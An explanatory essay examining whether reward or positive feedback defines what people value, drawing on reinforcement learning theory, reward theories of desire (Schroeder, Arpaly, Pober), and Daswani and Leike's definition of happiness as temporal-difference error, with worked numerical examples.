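# Reward signals and learned goals: can positive feedback define what people value?

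## The argument that goals rest on innate feedback

In the psychology of learning, positive feedback is a signal that follows an action or event and makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. Food works this way on a hungry animal. (Engineers use the term differently, for a loop that amplifies itself.) People are born responding to some signals in this way, and much of what they later learn to do builds on those responses. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how much of human wanting positive feedback explains. Some writers propose that happiness, or even value itself, is nothing but positive feedback, and critics reply that this definition is circular. The dispute also matters to computer scientists, who train AI systems with numerical rewards and need to know what goals that training produces.

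A commenter made a short version of this argument in a 2025 thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The commenter wrote that the end goal for humans is more or less happiness, which they first explained as more good emotions than bad over the long term. After an exchange with another participant, they broadened the definition to "the sum of any drives built into a human by evolution". They added that people mostly do things because they expect a reward, expect to avoid something bad, or have been shaped by past rewards and penalties to do them automatically. The commenter acknowledged exceptions and offered this account as a good approximation.

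Here is the argument in full, unstated steps included:

1. Evolution built drives into people, so that some events feel good or bad without any learning, and these events strengthen or weaken the behaviour that led to them.
2. People come to want everything else because experience ties it to those events.
3. So when people act, they act for reward they expect, or from a habit that past reward shaped.
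4. So what people ultimately want is the reward, and "happiness" is a fair name for it.
5. Happiness just is the sum of these drives and the feedback they give, and to value a thing is to be set up to get positive feedback from it.
6. So the fact that something gives positive feedback is a reason to value it.

The other participant brought up step 6, and the commenter never quite takes that step. The list includes it because it is the step that would matter most to someone deciding how to live.

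These steps make different kinds of claims. Steps 1 and 2 amount to an origin claim, that innate feedback produces and maintains people's learned goals. Step 4 is a content claim, that people ultimately want the feedback itself, such as pleasure. Step 5 is a definition claim about what the words "happiness" and "value" mean. Step 6 is a justification claim.

The first problem is in step 3, which says that people act for expected reward or from habit, as if the two were alike. Someone who acts for expected reward is aiming at that reward, whereas past reward explains a habitual act without being its purpose. Habits therefore support only the origin claim, and the content claim requires expected reward to be the motive every time.

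The commenter also says that evolution made people aim for happiness as a proxy for having lots of babies, but does not infer from this that people ultimately want babies. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* makes a related point, that natural selection worked only on reproductive fitness but did not faithfully pass that criterion on to the creatures it produced. If people's goals need not be aimed at what evolution selected for, it's hard to see why they must be aimed at the reward that shaped them.

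Step 5 changes the meaning of happiness from good emotions to the drives that evolution gave people. Under the earlier definition, anyone who knowingly chose the more miserable option could refute the claim that people aim at happiness. With the new definition, the claim means little more than "people act from their innate drives and from what grew out of them", which repeats the origin claim in words that sound like the content claim.

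Philosophers have long conflated claims about what motivates people with claims about what has value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes psychological hedonism, the view that only pleasure or pain motivates people, from ethical hedonism, the view that only pleasure has value and only pain has negative value. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, asserted both in the first two sentences of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, writing that pain and pleasure determine what people ought to do and what they will do. According to another entry in the encyclopedia, "hedonism" has been used ambiguously for all of these views. The feedback argument has the same ambiguity and adds another, because pleasure is a feeling, while a signal can strengthen behaviour whether or not anyone feels anything.

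### One chess player, four claims

Suppose a woman has come to love chess. Her father taught her when she was eight and praised her whenever she won. She is now forty and nobody praises her for it, but she still spends her Sunday evenings studying rook endings.

According to the origin claim, a chess player's love of the game grew out of past feedback. Her father's praise reinforced her playing, and later the small thrill of a combination that works perhaps did too. She would not have come to care about chess without some such feedback, and she would stop caring if she no longer got any. The claim does not establish what she wants when she plays.

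The content claim implies that the chess player wants the pleasure and plays to get it, so she should be willing to swap the game for anything that gives the same pleasure more easily. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* recounts a conversation about such a swap. The futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would replace the real thing. The narrator agreed that such pills were possible but said he would never take them. One man's refusal doesn't settle much, since he may be wrong about what he would do, but a defender of the content claim has to explain it away.

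If the definition claim is right, the woman values chess if it acts on her as positive feedback, and there is nothing more to valuing it. If the justification claim is right, she has a reason to keep playing on Sunday evenings because chess rewards her, and a man who is rewarded by slot machines has the same kind of reason to keep playing them.

She could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. She might accept every detail about her father and still hold that she plays because the game is beautiful. If she had instead loved chess from birth, the origin claim would be false of her, but the reward she gets from playing might still be a good reason to play.

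### Learned is not the same as instrumental

Much of the argument's appeal comes from two distinctions that look alike. One is between primary and learned reinforcers. A primary reinforcer strengthens behaviour without prior learning. In the second edition (2018) of their textbook on reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from reward, the computer scientists Sutton and Barto attribute this effect to mechanisms that evolved in the nervous system. Their examples include the taste of nourishing food, sexual contact and successful escape. A learned reinforcer, which psychologists also call "conditioned" or "secondary", strengthens behaviour only because it has been paired with another reinforcer. Money is the standard example.

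A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake. The LessWrong commenter describes such goals as things you value "because you just kind of do", and philosophers also call them ultimate or intrinsic desires. An instrumental goal is something a person wants only because they believe it leads to something else.

The first distinction is about how something came to influence behaviour, and the second is about whether a person now wants it for its own sake or as a means to something else. The two can vary independently. Chess is clearly a learned reinforcer for the woman, yet it may well be a terminal goal of hers. Conversely, a man with flu who forces down soup in order to recover is eating for an instrumental reason, though food is a primary reinforcer. Anyone who reads "learned" as "instrumental" will wrongly think that the origin claim proves the content claim.

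A reward signal also differs from a value estimate. A learning system uses the reward signal to strengthen or weaken what it just did, while the value estimate is its prediction of the reward still to come from a given situation. For a program that learns chess, Sutton and Barto suggest a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Almost every position therefore carries no reward, but some still deserve a high value estimate because they tend to lead to wins. Sutton and Barto warn against adding rewards for captured pieces, since the program might then find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Haas gives an everyday example in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high expected value because it leads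 to the coffee.

When Sutton and Barto write that without rewards there could be no values, they use "value" as a technical term for an estimate of future reward. They mean that without rewards there would be nothing for these estimates to predict. If we read "values" as what people hold dear, the sentence becomes the claim that reward defines what people value, which nobody has argued for.

### How a bell becomes a reward

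The simplest learning rule fits on one line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the estimated value of a cue, r is the reward that follows it this time, and α is a step size between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the learner got and the reward it predicted. For example, suppose a dog hears a bell and then gets food. The food counts as r = 1, α is 0.5, and V starts at 0 because the bell means nothing to the dog yet.

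| Pairing | V before | Error (r − V) | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

After n pairings, V = 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so the dog's estimate approaches 1, and each pairing raises it half as much as the one before. If the food stops after three pairings, r drops to 0 and the estimate halves on each trial, from 0.875 to 0.4375 and then to about 0.22.

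In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of animal conditioning that uses this rule with one addition. When several cues occur together, the animal compares the reward with the *sum* of their estimates. This explains a result that Sutton and Barto describe in rabbits. Once rabbits have learned that a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye, they learn almost nothing about a light shown with the tone, even though the puff follows it every time. Similarly, if a light is added to the bell when the bell's estimate is 0.875, the error is only 0.125, so the bell and light each gain 0.0625, their estimates sum to 1, and learning stops. On its own, the light would have reached 0.5 after one pairing. So step 2 of the argument is too loose, because a cue must be paired with reward that the animal did not already expect.

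So far the bell merely predicts food. For it to act as a reward, the error must also register changes in what the learner expects, and the rule above has no place for that. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed, supplies one:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is the estimate for the present situation, V(next) is the estimate for the one that follows, and γ is a discount on later reward, set to 1 in this example. The dog now sees a black square and then hears the bell, but gets no food. When the bell rings, r is 0, V(next) is the bell's 0.875, and V(now) is the square's 0. The error is therefore 0.875, and the square's estimate rises to about 0.44. The bell has raised the square's estimate as food earlier raised the bell's. Pavlov reported the real experiment, with a metronome instead of a bell. After ten trials, a dog salivated at the sight of a black square that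 food had never followed. The bell can also strengthen actions. If pressing a lever sounds the bell, the jump in expectation strengthens the pressing, which is what it means for the bell to be a learned reinforcer. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, applied mathematicians developed algorithms of this kind while psychologists were building their own models, and both update an estimate by a prediction error.

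However, the bell's own estimated value halves each time it rings without food. By the second trial it has fallen to about 0.44, equal to the square's, so the square's value stops rising, and from the third trial it declines. Sutton and Barto report the same rise and fall in animals, unless the experimenter occasionally brings back the food. The chess player's father stopped praising her decades ago, and a learned reinforcer cut off from its source should have faded by now. A defender of the origin claim therefore has to find something that still rewards her on Sunday evenings.

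In the bell example, r = 1 is simply stipulated. The designer of a chess program can also stipulate rewards, but nobody assigns them to a person or a dog. Haas takes up this puzzle from Juechems and Summerfield, who call it the paradox of reward. The taste of an apple is a sensation, and the animal itself must somehow turn it into a reward. Evolved mechanisms may do this, as in step 1. Haas also describes a possibility that fits the argument less well. People may set themselves goals, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and reward may be a by-product of measuring the distance to them. In those cases the goal would come first and produce the reward. Haas treats the two accounts as complementary and leaves the matter open. That seems right, but step 2 requires the question to be settled.

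Sutton and Barto propose a "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. This comes close to the claim that positive feedback defines what people value. But the hypothesis is a proposal about how to model goals, and they think it unlikely that an animal's brain contains a single signal of this kind.

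### What "circular" can mean

Critics often call the argument circular, and they mean several things by it. One kind of circle is a harmless loop of causes. The woman plays chess because she enjoys it, gets better because she plays, and enjoys it more because she is better.

Defining valuing a thing as getting positive feedback from it is circular if positive feedback is then defined as feedback that people value, because each term is defined by the other. To avoid this, a defender of the definition must say what "positive" means without mentioning value, for instance by pointing to the feedback's effect on later behaviour.

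Avoiding a circular definition in this way invites another objection, that the explanation is empty. If the only evidence that chess reinforces her playing is that she keeps playing, then saying she keeps playing because chess reinforces it only repeats that fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl answered that the explanation is not empty if a reinforcer found in one situation also works in others.

Finally, a justification can assume its conclusion. If someone asks why people should pursue what rewards them, the answer may be that people are built to pursue it. That answer can persuade only someone who already accepts that being built to pursue something is a reason to pursue it, and the other participant in the LessWrong thread denied that it is.

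## The view that to want something is for it to act as a reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder tries to define wanting in terms of feedback without circularity. He and Nomy Arpaly later built a moral psychology on this definition in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Their reward theory of desire holds that to desire P intrinsically, meaning for its own sake, is "to constitute P as a reward". A reward is whatever triggers a kind of learning that makes the behaviour leading to it more likely. On this theory, the chess player wants to play chess for its own sake if good games trigger that learning in her brain.

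People usually enjoy getting what they want, and they usually try to get it, but Schroeder treats both as common effects of desire rather than part of its definition. As Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, a reward in this technical sense need not follow any effort. An unexpected smile from a stranger counts as a reward if it drives the learning.

This is a definition claim about desire, and it doesn't imply the content claim. The woman wants the game, and the learning signal is only what makes it true that she wants it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* nevertheless sees in the theory a kind of psychological egoism, in which reward for the agent drives every action. That seems wrong. If a mother wants her son to recover from pneumonia, and wants it for his sake, she gets the learning signal, but it responds to his recovery.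 As the same reviewer notes, Arpaly and Schroeder do not hold that people should aim to satisfy their desires, so they don't make the justification claim either.

### Radioman

Most philosophers define desire by action instead. *Desire* (2009), Schroeder's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the simplest version, in which to desire P is to be disposed to act so as to bring P about. But a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter without wanting to. A more careful version requires a disposition to do whatever she *believes* will bring P about. This rules out stuttering, but not the philosopher Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. The belief itself, perhaps by making him nervous, leads him to serve that way.

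Schroeder adds that people seem to desire things no action could bring about, for instance that a committee decide in their favour whatever they do. This objection is weaker because, as Metapsychology's review of *Three Faces of Desire* points out, a defender of the action view can reply that it covers only desires proper, not wishes. In their introduction to the collection *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call the action view the main dogma about desire and complain that philosophers rarely defend it in detail. They also list a dogma from neuroscience, that the reward system is the key to desire.

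Warren Quinn devised an influential counterexample to the action view. He imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do this to hear anything, gets no pleasure from it, and can give no reason for it. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that "Radioman" acts intentionally and not by reflex. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. He therefore passes even the careful version of the action test, yet it sounds wrong to say that he wants the radios on.

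Arpaly and Schroeder's theory does not count Radioman as wanting the radios on, because a bare tendency to produce a result does not make that result a reward. Smithies and Weiss also deny that he wants them on, but they think this is because he lacks feeling.

### Finding desire in the brain

People don't learn the word "desire" by studying reinforcement, so Schroeder needs a reason to define desire in terms of it. His method resembles the way chemists found out what water is. People first identified water as the clear stuff in rivers, and chemists later discovered that this stuff is H₂O. Pober calls this method "natural kindism" when it is applied to the mind. A philosopher starts with the effects that people associate with a mental state, looks to psychology and neuroscience for their cause, and identifies the state with that cause if it is a single kind. But when Paul Griffiths applied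 the method to emotion, he found that anger and other basic emotions had one kind of cause and the "higher" emotions another. He concluded that emotion is at best two kinds and that scientists should drop the single term.

The familiar effects of desire are action, pleasure and certain habits of thought and attention. Schroeder argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system causes them all. Carolyn Morillo had already applied the method to the same system, but she identified dopamine release with pleasure and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder takes pleasure to be one effect of the system, partly because rats that have lost the system still seem to enjoy tastes, and he identifies the system's own output with learning. Their disagreement about whether pleasure belongs in the definition of desire therefore depends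 on a disputed question in neuroscience.

Arpaly and Schroeder also point to people with Parkinson's disease, whose dopamine system is damaged and who lose their motivation to act. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that this shows only that desires need the dopamine system to produce action. Some desires, such as those that come from judging what would be best, might still arise elsewhere. This objection seems right, so the theory is a good account of some desires but a conjecture about the rest.

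The theory does handle the strength of desires well. A sleepy father does less for his daughter, although he wants her to do well just as much as before. Someone who measures desire by readiness to act has trouble accounting for this. A reward theorist can account for it easily, because the theory treats readiness to act as only an effect of desire.

### Received and expected reward

According to Pober, the reward system continually computes two quantities. Received reward is the amount the learner is getting now, and expected reward is a prediction of the amount about to come. These correspond to r and V in the rule for the dog and the bell, and the prediction error is the learning signal.

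Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer with a more experienced partner. Juan sees his partner approach and takes a matching step back. The partner smiles and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, then the smile, or something it signifies, was a reward for him. He presumably wanted the smile as an instance of something he wants for its own sake, such as his partner's approval.

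If, for example, Juan expected 0.2 and the smile was worth 1, the error is 0.8, and he becomes more likely to take that step again. After a year with the same partner he expects the full 1, so the error is 0 and he learns nothing from the smile. But he still wants approval, so the desire can't be the learning signal itself. Schroeder identifies the desire with a lasting arrangement of the brain in which any representation of approval helps produce the signal. Pober compares such a desire to a light bulb, which exists whether or not anyone has flipped the switch. On this view, people also keep their desires while they are asleep.

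### Frog legs and a candy bar

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system, but he thinks they should have tied desire to expected reward rather than received reward.

He uses two stories to motivate the change. Marge has never eaten frog legs and is sure she will hate them. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one on a whim, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and he finds it far too sweet. According to the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the Milky Way.

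Both verdicts sound wrong, but a defender of the view can explain them. Perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Homer may have wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would have it. Pober concedes that this reply is possible but says his case does not depend on the stories.

He also infers too quickly from the bar's negative learning signal that Homer did not want it. A negative signal means only that the reward was smaller than expected. If Homer expected a reward of 1 and received 0.4, the error is −0.6, but the chocolate still rewarded him a little, so on the original theory he still wanted it a little. The theory implies that he didn't want it at all only if the bar gave him no reward, which is how Pober describes the case elsewhere.

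On the revised theory, to desire P is for one's reward system to predict that P will be rewarding. The lasting state behind the desire is a readiness to respond to cues that predict P. A monkey wants juice if its reward system responds to signs that juice is coming. Believing that P will be rewarding isn't enough, so Homer's watering mouth is better evidence that he wants chocolate than anything he would have said about it.

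The two versions also differ over how desires end. Suppose the bars are now worth 0 to Homer. His expectation shrinks with each one he eats, as the dog's did when the food stopped. If the size of the expectation is the strength of the desire, then Homer's desire fades gradually on Pober's theory. On the original theory, it was gone before he walked into the shop. Pober's theory is closer here to what people ordinarily mean by "want".

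But Pober's version ties desire for P to *learned* cues for P, with the awkward consequence that a newborn who has never fed would not yet want milk, even if the first taste will reward her. He accepts that his theory leaves out things people have no idea they will like, and says there are very few of these. Unless some cues work without learning, they would include nearly everything for a newborn, and the drives that evolution built into people would not count as desires until experience had attached cues to them.

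### Which comes first, the wanting or the reward?

Pober's main argument is about timing. Desires lead people to try to get things, and trying comes before getting. When the dog hears the bell, expected reward rises at once, but received reward doesn't change until the food arrives. Recordings from monkeys show the learning signal moving in this way, from the juice to a light that predicts it. Only expected reward changes early enough to cause the action, so a desire that is currently moving someone must be activity in expected reward. Pober adds that a standing desire is the same thing when inactive, as an unlit bulb is the same bulb, so standing desires are states of expected reward too.

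Arpaly and Schroeder could best resist this argument at its last step. They hold that intrinsic desires commonly cause impulses to act but need not do so. They could say that the dog's standing desire for food made the bell worth learning about, and that the expectation carries that desire's influence forward to the moment of action. A cause doesn't have to come immediately before its effect. This defence works for the dog and for Juan, but less well for Homer. His expectation has outlived the reward that produced it, so no current state on the received side explains why he bought the bar.

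Arpaly and Schroeder considered the expected-reward view and rejected it. They argued that a desire, unlike a prediction, can't be true or false. For example, a man who wants sunshine tomorrow hasn't made a mistake if it rains.

In reply, Pober draws on the philosopher Bence Nanay, who separates what a mental state represents from what its owner does with it. Suppose a man believes it will be sunny tomorrow and also wants it to be. The belief and the desire represent the same state of affairs, which will either come about or not, but they differ in what he should do with them. If he wakes to grey skies, he should give up the belief. He need not give up the desire, and if he owned a weather machine, he should use it to bring out the sun. Pober concludes that a desire can have the content of a prediction, provided that people don't treat it as they treat predictive beliefs.

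But the reward system treats its expectations in just that way. When the Milky Way disappoints, the system lowers its estimate to fit what happened, as a man stops believing it is sunny when he sees the clouds. An expectation of reward also moves people to act, so Pober could say that it works as both a belief and a desire. Philosophers call such hybrids "besires", but whether they exist is controversial, and Pober's reply would depend on them.

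The philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees with Pober that desires can be correct or incorrect. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a post about his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, he argues that a desire represents the adaptive value of an option and can get that value wrong. But unlike Pober, he includes pleasure in his definition of desire. On his account, when a person imagines doing something, valuation networks in the brain respond with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how the person represents the outcome. To want the outcome is to represent it in this way. Because this happens before the person acts, Carruthers's view passes the timing test as well as Pober's does, so timing alone gives no reason to prefer a definition without pleasure. Carruthers also allows for unconscious pleasure, for instance in signals from the gut about sugar and fat. This narrows his disagreement with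 reward theorists, since an unfelt pleasure that guides learning and choice is much like their reward.

### What an addict wants

The choice between received and expected reward matters for blame. Arpaly and Schroeder compare two parents who leave their infants in a freezing car overnight, one to take cocaine and the other to watch a football match. Both have done something terrible, but most people would probably judge the cocaine user a little less harshly.

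On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, addictive drugs make the reward system overestimate how much reward the next dose will bring. Suppose a dose gives an addict a reward of 3, but his reward system keeps predicting 10. If the strength of a desire is the reward received, he wants the drug at strength 3, and the other 7 units of motivation come from the faulty prediction. A football fan who expects 10 and gets 10 is acting fully on what he wants. Arpaly and Schroeder think people deserve blame for what their intrinsic desires show about them, so on their view the addict deserves less blame than the fan.

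If Pober is right, this excuse fails, because the inflated expectation is the desire, and the addict wants the drug at strength 10. Pober thinks there are probably other grounds for excusing addicts and takes no side on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of blame. He also warns that he is translating the neuroscience. Berridge and Robinson, who supplied the findings about addiction, do not think the brain structures in question compute expected and received reward.

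The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rejects the excuse for a different reason. The reviewer thinks cravings are what strong desires are like when unsatisfied, so there is no reason to call them out of proportion to the desire. Arpaly and Schroeder also blame habit for much of what addicts do. But people can often stop a tic once someone points it out, which is not true of addiction, and cruelty is no easier to forgive when it is habitual. The reviewer suggests instead that addicts are excused because their desire is strong enough to overwhelm self-control. That explanation is more natural, and it fits Pober's version, since both grant that the addict wants the drug very much.

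Addiction also shows that a theory of desire is not enough for a theory of value. On either version, a man can want heroin badly while thinking it worthless and wishing he didn't want it. A defender of the definition claim has to add something to account for his values, perhaps a desire about which desires to have. The philosopher David Lewis used such second-order desires in his account of valuing. With that addition, reward learning would supply at most part of the definition.

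### Wanting without learning, and learning without wanting

A woman who lost all reward-based learning after an injury could still think about water when thirsty, go to the tap and be glad to drink. According to the reward theory, she would want nothing. Goldman (2017), in *What desires are, and are not*, argues that Arpaly and Schroeder have given neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for desire. He prefers a cluster account, which lists features that together are enough for a clear case of desire, though none of them is necessary or sufficient on its own. The injured woman would easily count as wanting water on this account.

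A reward theorist might compare the injured woman's supposed desire to fool's gold, which looks right but has the wrong composition. People let chemists overrule appearances about gold, but it is far from clear that they would let a neuroscientist tell a thirsty woman that she doesn't want water. Pober claims more modestly that desires are states of the reward system in the relevant species. The injured woman might then be an atypical human case, and a creature from elsewhere could have desires with a different physical basis. This is easier to believe, but it makes the theory an account of how desire works in humans and similar animals rather than of what wanting is.

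Hunger is also a difficult case for this view. In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder treats even the desire for food as instrumental. Because it comes and goes with appetite, he takes it to serve lasting, unconscious desires to keep blood sugar, salt and so on near their set points. Leonard Katz, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2005, objects that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants something besides a steady internal state for its own sake. He also thinks that Schroeder relies on two senses of "reward": the ordinary sense, something a person wants and gets for having done something, and the psychologist's sense, whatever reinforces behaviour. If these are the same thing, a theory of reinforcement will reveal what wanting is. If they are not, the argument needs other support, presumably from neuroscience.

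The opposite test case is a creature that learns from reward but has none of the other usual features of desire. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Schroeder admits that, on his theory, a creature that by its nature cannot move or feel could still want sunny days, and that this is likely to seem outlandish.

In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan accepts the result and concludes that some reinforcement-learning programs could plausibly have desires, since the theory requires neither consciousness nor bodily movement. Tan partly relies on the Weather Watchers, creatures invented by the philosopher Galen Strawson that cannot act but feel delight at light showers and despair under cloud. They make it plausible that desire doesn't require action. But Strawson used creatures of this kind to support a *pleasure* theory of desire, and the creatures seem to want good weather because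 they have feelings about it.

Tan argues that reward doesn't require pleasure, citing a 1991 experiment on hospitalized heroin addicts. They would press a lever three thousand times in forty-five minutes for a dose of morphine they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. This is good evidence that something can motivate people without pleasing them, but weaker evidence for the reward theory in particular, because a philosopher who defines desire by action would predict the same lever-pressing.

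The hardest case is a Radioman whose brain has the right learning signal. Suppose that whenever a radio comes on, the signal fires and strengthens whatever he just did, and that it also comes to fire at cues such as the sight of a dial. He becomes very good at finding radios, but he still feels nothing about them and can't say what is good about turning them on. Pober mentions such a Radioman in a note and leaves the case for other work. Both versions of the reward theory imply that he now wants radios on. But the problem with Quinn's Radioman seemed to be that radios had no appeal for him, and it's hard to see how an unfelt signal would give them any.

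Smithies and Weiss's argument also applies to this Radioman. They hold that a person has a reason to do something only if, on reflection, it would be rational for that person to believe so. Quinn's Radioman has to discover his disposition by watching what he does, and even then it gives him no reason to turn on a radio. Since they think real desires provide reasons, they conclude that he has no such desire. A learning signal that never reaches consciousness is just as hidden from reflection. Reward theorists can reply that desires explain what people do and don't always count in favour of doing it. They could then say that Radioman wants the radios on, but they would also have to accept that wanting something may give a person no reason to get it.

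## Happiness as doing better than expected

Schroeder and Pober use reward learning to define wanting. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use it to define happiness. They propose that a reinforcement learner's happiness at any moment is its temporal-difference error, the quantity that let the bell act as a reward for the dog:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

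The two Vs are the agent's estimates, before and after the step, of the reward still to come, and they may be wrong. The discount γ was 1 for the dog. With γ = 0.9 and one step a day, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each day the agent has to wait. The agent is happy if δ is positive and unhappy if it is negative.

Daswani and Leike leave open whether such an agent feels anything. They think this is a separate problem, and that solving it might show us which agents' happiness we should care about.

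### A pay rise

Suppose a woman earns 10 a day and expects to earn it forever. With γ = 0.9, her future is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. One day she gets her usual 10 and learns that her pay will permanently rise to 12 a day from tomorrow. Her future from tomorrow is now worth 120, or 108 discounted to today.

| Day | r | γV(next) | V(now) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
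| Before the news | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Day of the news | 10 | 108 | 100 | 18 |
| Every day after | 12 | 108 | 120 | 0 |

She continues to receive the extra money, but it makes her happy for only a day. If her employer later cancels the rise, her happiness is 12 + 90 − 120 = −18 for one day and then returns to 0.

The total depends on how she finds out. Suppose nobody tells her, and she revises her estimate by half of each day's error. Her first larger pay packet gives δ = 12 + 90 − 100 = 2, the next gives 1.9, and the errors shrink towards 0, adding up to 40. If she revised by only a tenth of each error, they would add up to 200, so on this definition she would gain more happiness in total by learning more slowly.

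Daswani and Leike divide δ into "payout", the difference between the reward and what the agent expected it to be, and "good news", the change in what the agent expects later. The woman's 18 is all good news. In their example, Mary is on a budget flight when an attendant gives her a free drink, and then she hears over the intercom that the engines have failed. The drink is a small positive payout, but the news is terrible, so she is unhappy. If Mary had been afraid of flying and had expected a crash all along, the announcement would hardly change her expectations. The drink would then leave her happy on balance under this definition, though few people would describe her that way.

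Both payout and good news can come from luck or from pessimism, meaning lower expectations than the facts warrant. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however good or bad its life is, because it has no pessimism and its luck averages out. An agent that judges its prospects by the best it could do, but does less than that, has lower expected happiness. If the woman could earn 12 on any day she chose but keeps taking the job that pays 10, then δ = 10 + 108 − 120 = −2 every day.

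### Why not count the rewards?

Daswani and Leike want a definition of happiness to have four properties. Happiness should not depend on the scale a designer chooses for the rewards, should depend only on information the agent has, should be comparable between agents, and should agree with data about people. They therefore reject the simpler definition that an agent is happier the more reward it gets.

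Reward is a poor measure of happiness because its size depends on an arbitrary scale. If a designer adds 1,000 to every reward, the agent receives far more, but the differences in value between its choices stay the same. The added constant cancels out of δ once the agent has learned the new values. But multiplying every reward by 5 also multiplies δ by 5, so only the sign of δ is independent of the scale. Daswani and Leike admit that their definition therefore can't be used to compare how happy two agents are, though one agent can work out how happy it would be in the other's place.

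The argument about the constant assumes that the agent can't leave. Suppose the woman can quit, after which she gets 0 forever. She should quit a job that gives her −10 a day and keep one that gives her +10, so adding 20 to the job's daily reward changes what she should do. Living things can often walk away from what hurts them, so the zero point matters for them.

A story about a drug trial gives Daswani and Leike better support. Alice knows that the drug gives intense pleasure but shortens the good part of life, and that some participants get a placebo. Each morning the injection feels wonderful, and from this she learns that she is getting the drug. Her rewards are rising, but she is unhappy. In this case, δ fits the ordinary meaning of happiness better than reward does.

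### Why an agent can't aim at it

Suppose the woman still earns 10 a day but never stops believing that her future is worth only 80. Then δ = 10 + 72 − 80 = 2 every day. If she thinks it is worth nothing, δ is 10, and if she is sure it is worth −1,000, δ is 110. The lower her estimate, the higher δ is, without limit. An agent that tried to maximize δ and could adjust its own estimates would therefore do best by making them as low as it could. But it could then no longer use them to judge which actions are better, and Daswani and Leike note that it would not do anything sensible.

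Requiring the agent to keep its estimates accurate doesn't help. Its expected happiness is then zero whatever policy it follows, so a life with a reward of 12 a day scores no better than one with 10.

Maximizing δ works in one case, when the agent fixes in advance what every situation is worth. Each later V is then added once and subtracted once in the discounted sum of the agent's errors, so these terms cancel and leave the discounted total of its rewards minus the starting V. For the pay rise, that is 118 − 100 = 18. Since the starting V is a constant, maximizing happiness is the same as maximizing reward. But the agent can no longer learn, so Daswani and Leike are right that an agent pursuing its own happiness has stopped being a reinforcement learner. They suggest asking instead which environments would make a given learner happy.

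If happiness is δ, someone who works for years to get a better job could have become happier much sooner by lowering her hopes. That she chose the job counts against the LessWrong commenter's claim that people aim at happiness.

Pessimism can also backfire when the agent has to act on it. Daswani and Leike describe an agent that can stay in a state with no reward, or lose 1 by moving to a state that gives a reward of 2 at every step. A slightly pessimistic agent never moves, and its happiness stays at 0. A slightly optimistic one has one bad step, then gets more reward than it expects until its estimates catch up. *The pursuit of happiness*, a paper on habituation, gives another reason to avoid permanently low expectations. In its simulations, agents learned faster in many environments when their reward included comparisons with adaptive expectations, although those comparisons often made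 them unhappy.

### Gambling for small sums

The best human evidence comes from experiments in which people gamble and report how they feel. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) had 26 people make 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The participants rated their happiness after every two or three choices. On average they turned a £20 stake into £28.51, but their happiness did not rise. It went from 60 to 54 out of 100, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

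A weighted sum of three things predicted the ratings: the certain rewards people chose, the expected value of the gambles they chose, and the difference between each gamble's outcome and its expected value. Each trial counted about 0.61 times as much as the one after it, so a pound won five trials ago had only 8% of the effect of a pound won on the latest trial. On average, the model explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings.

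Daswani and Leike quote the weights as 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction error. A gamble between £2 and nothing has an expected value of £1, so winning adds 0.35 + 0.8 = 1.15 to the happiness score and losing adds 0.35 − 0.8 = −0.45. If the gamble is instead between nothing and a loss of £2, getting nothing adds −0.35 + 0.8 = 0.45. Getting nothing therefore makes people happier or less happy depending on what else might have happened.

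If the weights on expected value and prediction error were equal, the expected value would cancel out, and happiness after a gamble would follow the winnings. Because the weight on prediction error is larger (0.8 versus 0.35), high expectations reduce happiness overall, even though they raise it while people wait. Rutledge and colleagues checked this with 21 people by hiding half of the outcomes. Choosing a promising gamble made participants happier even when they never learned the result. When they did learn it, the same result made them less happy if they had expected more.

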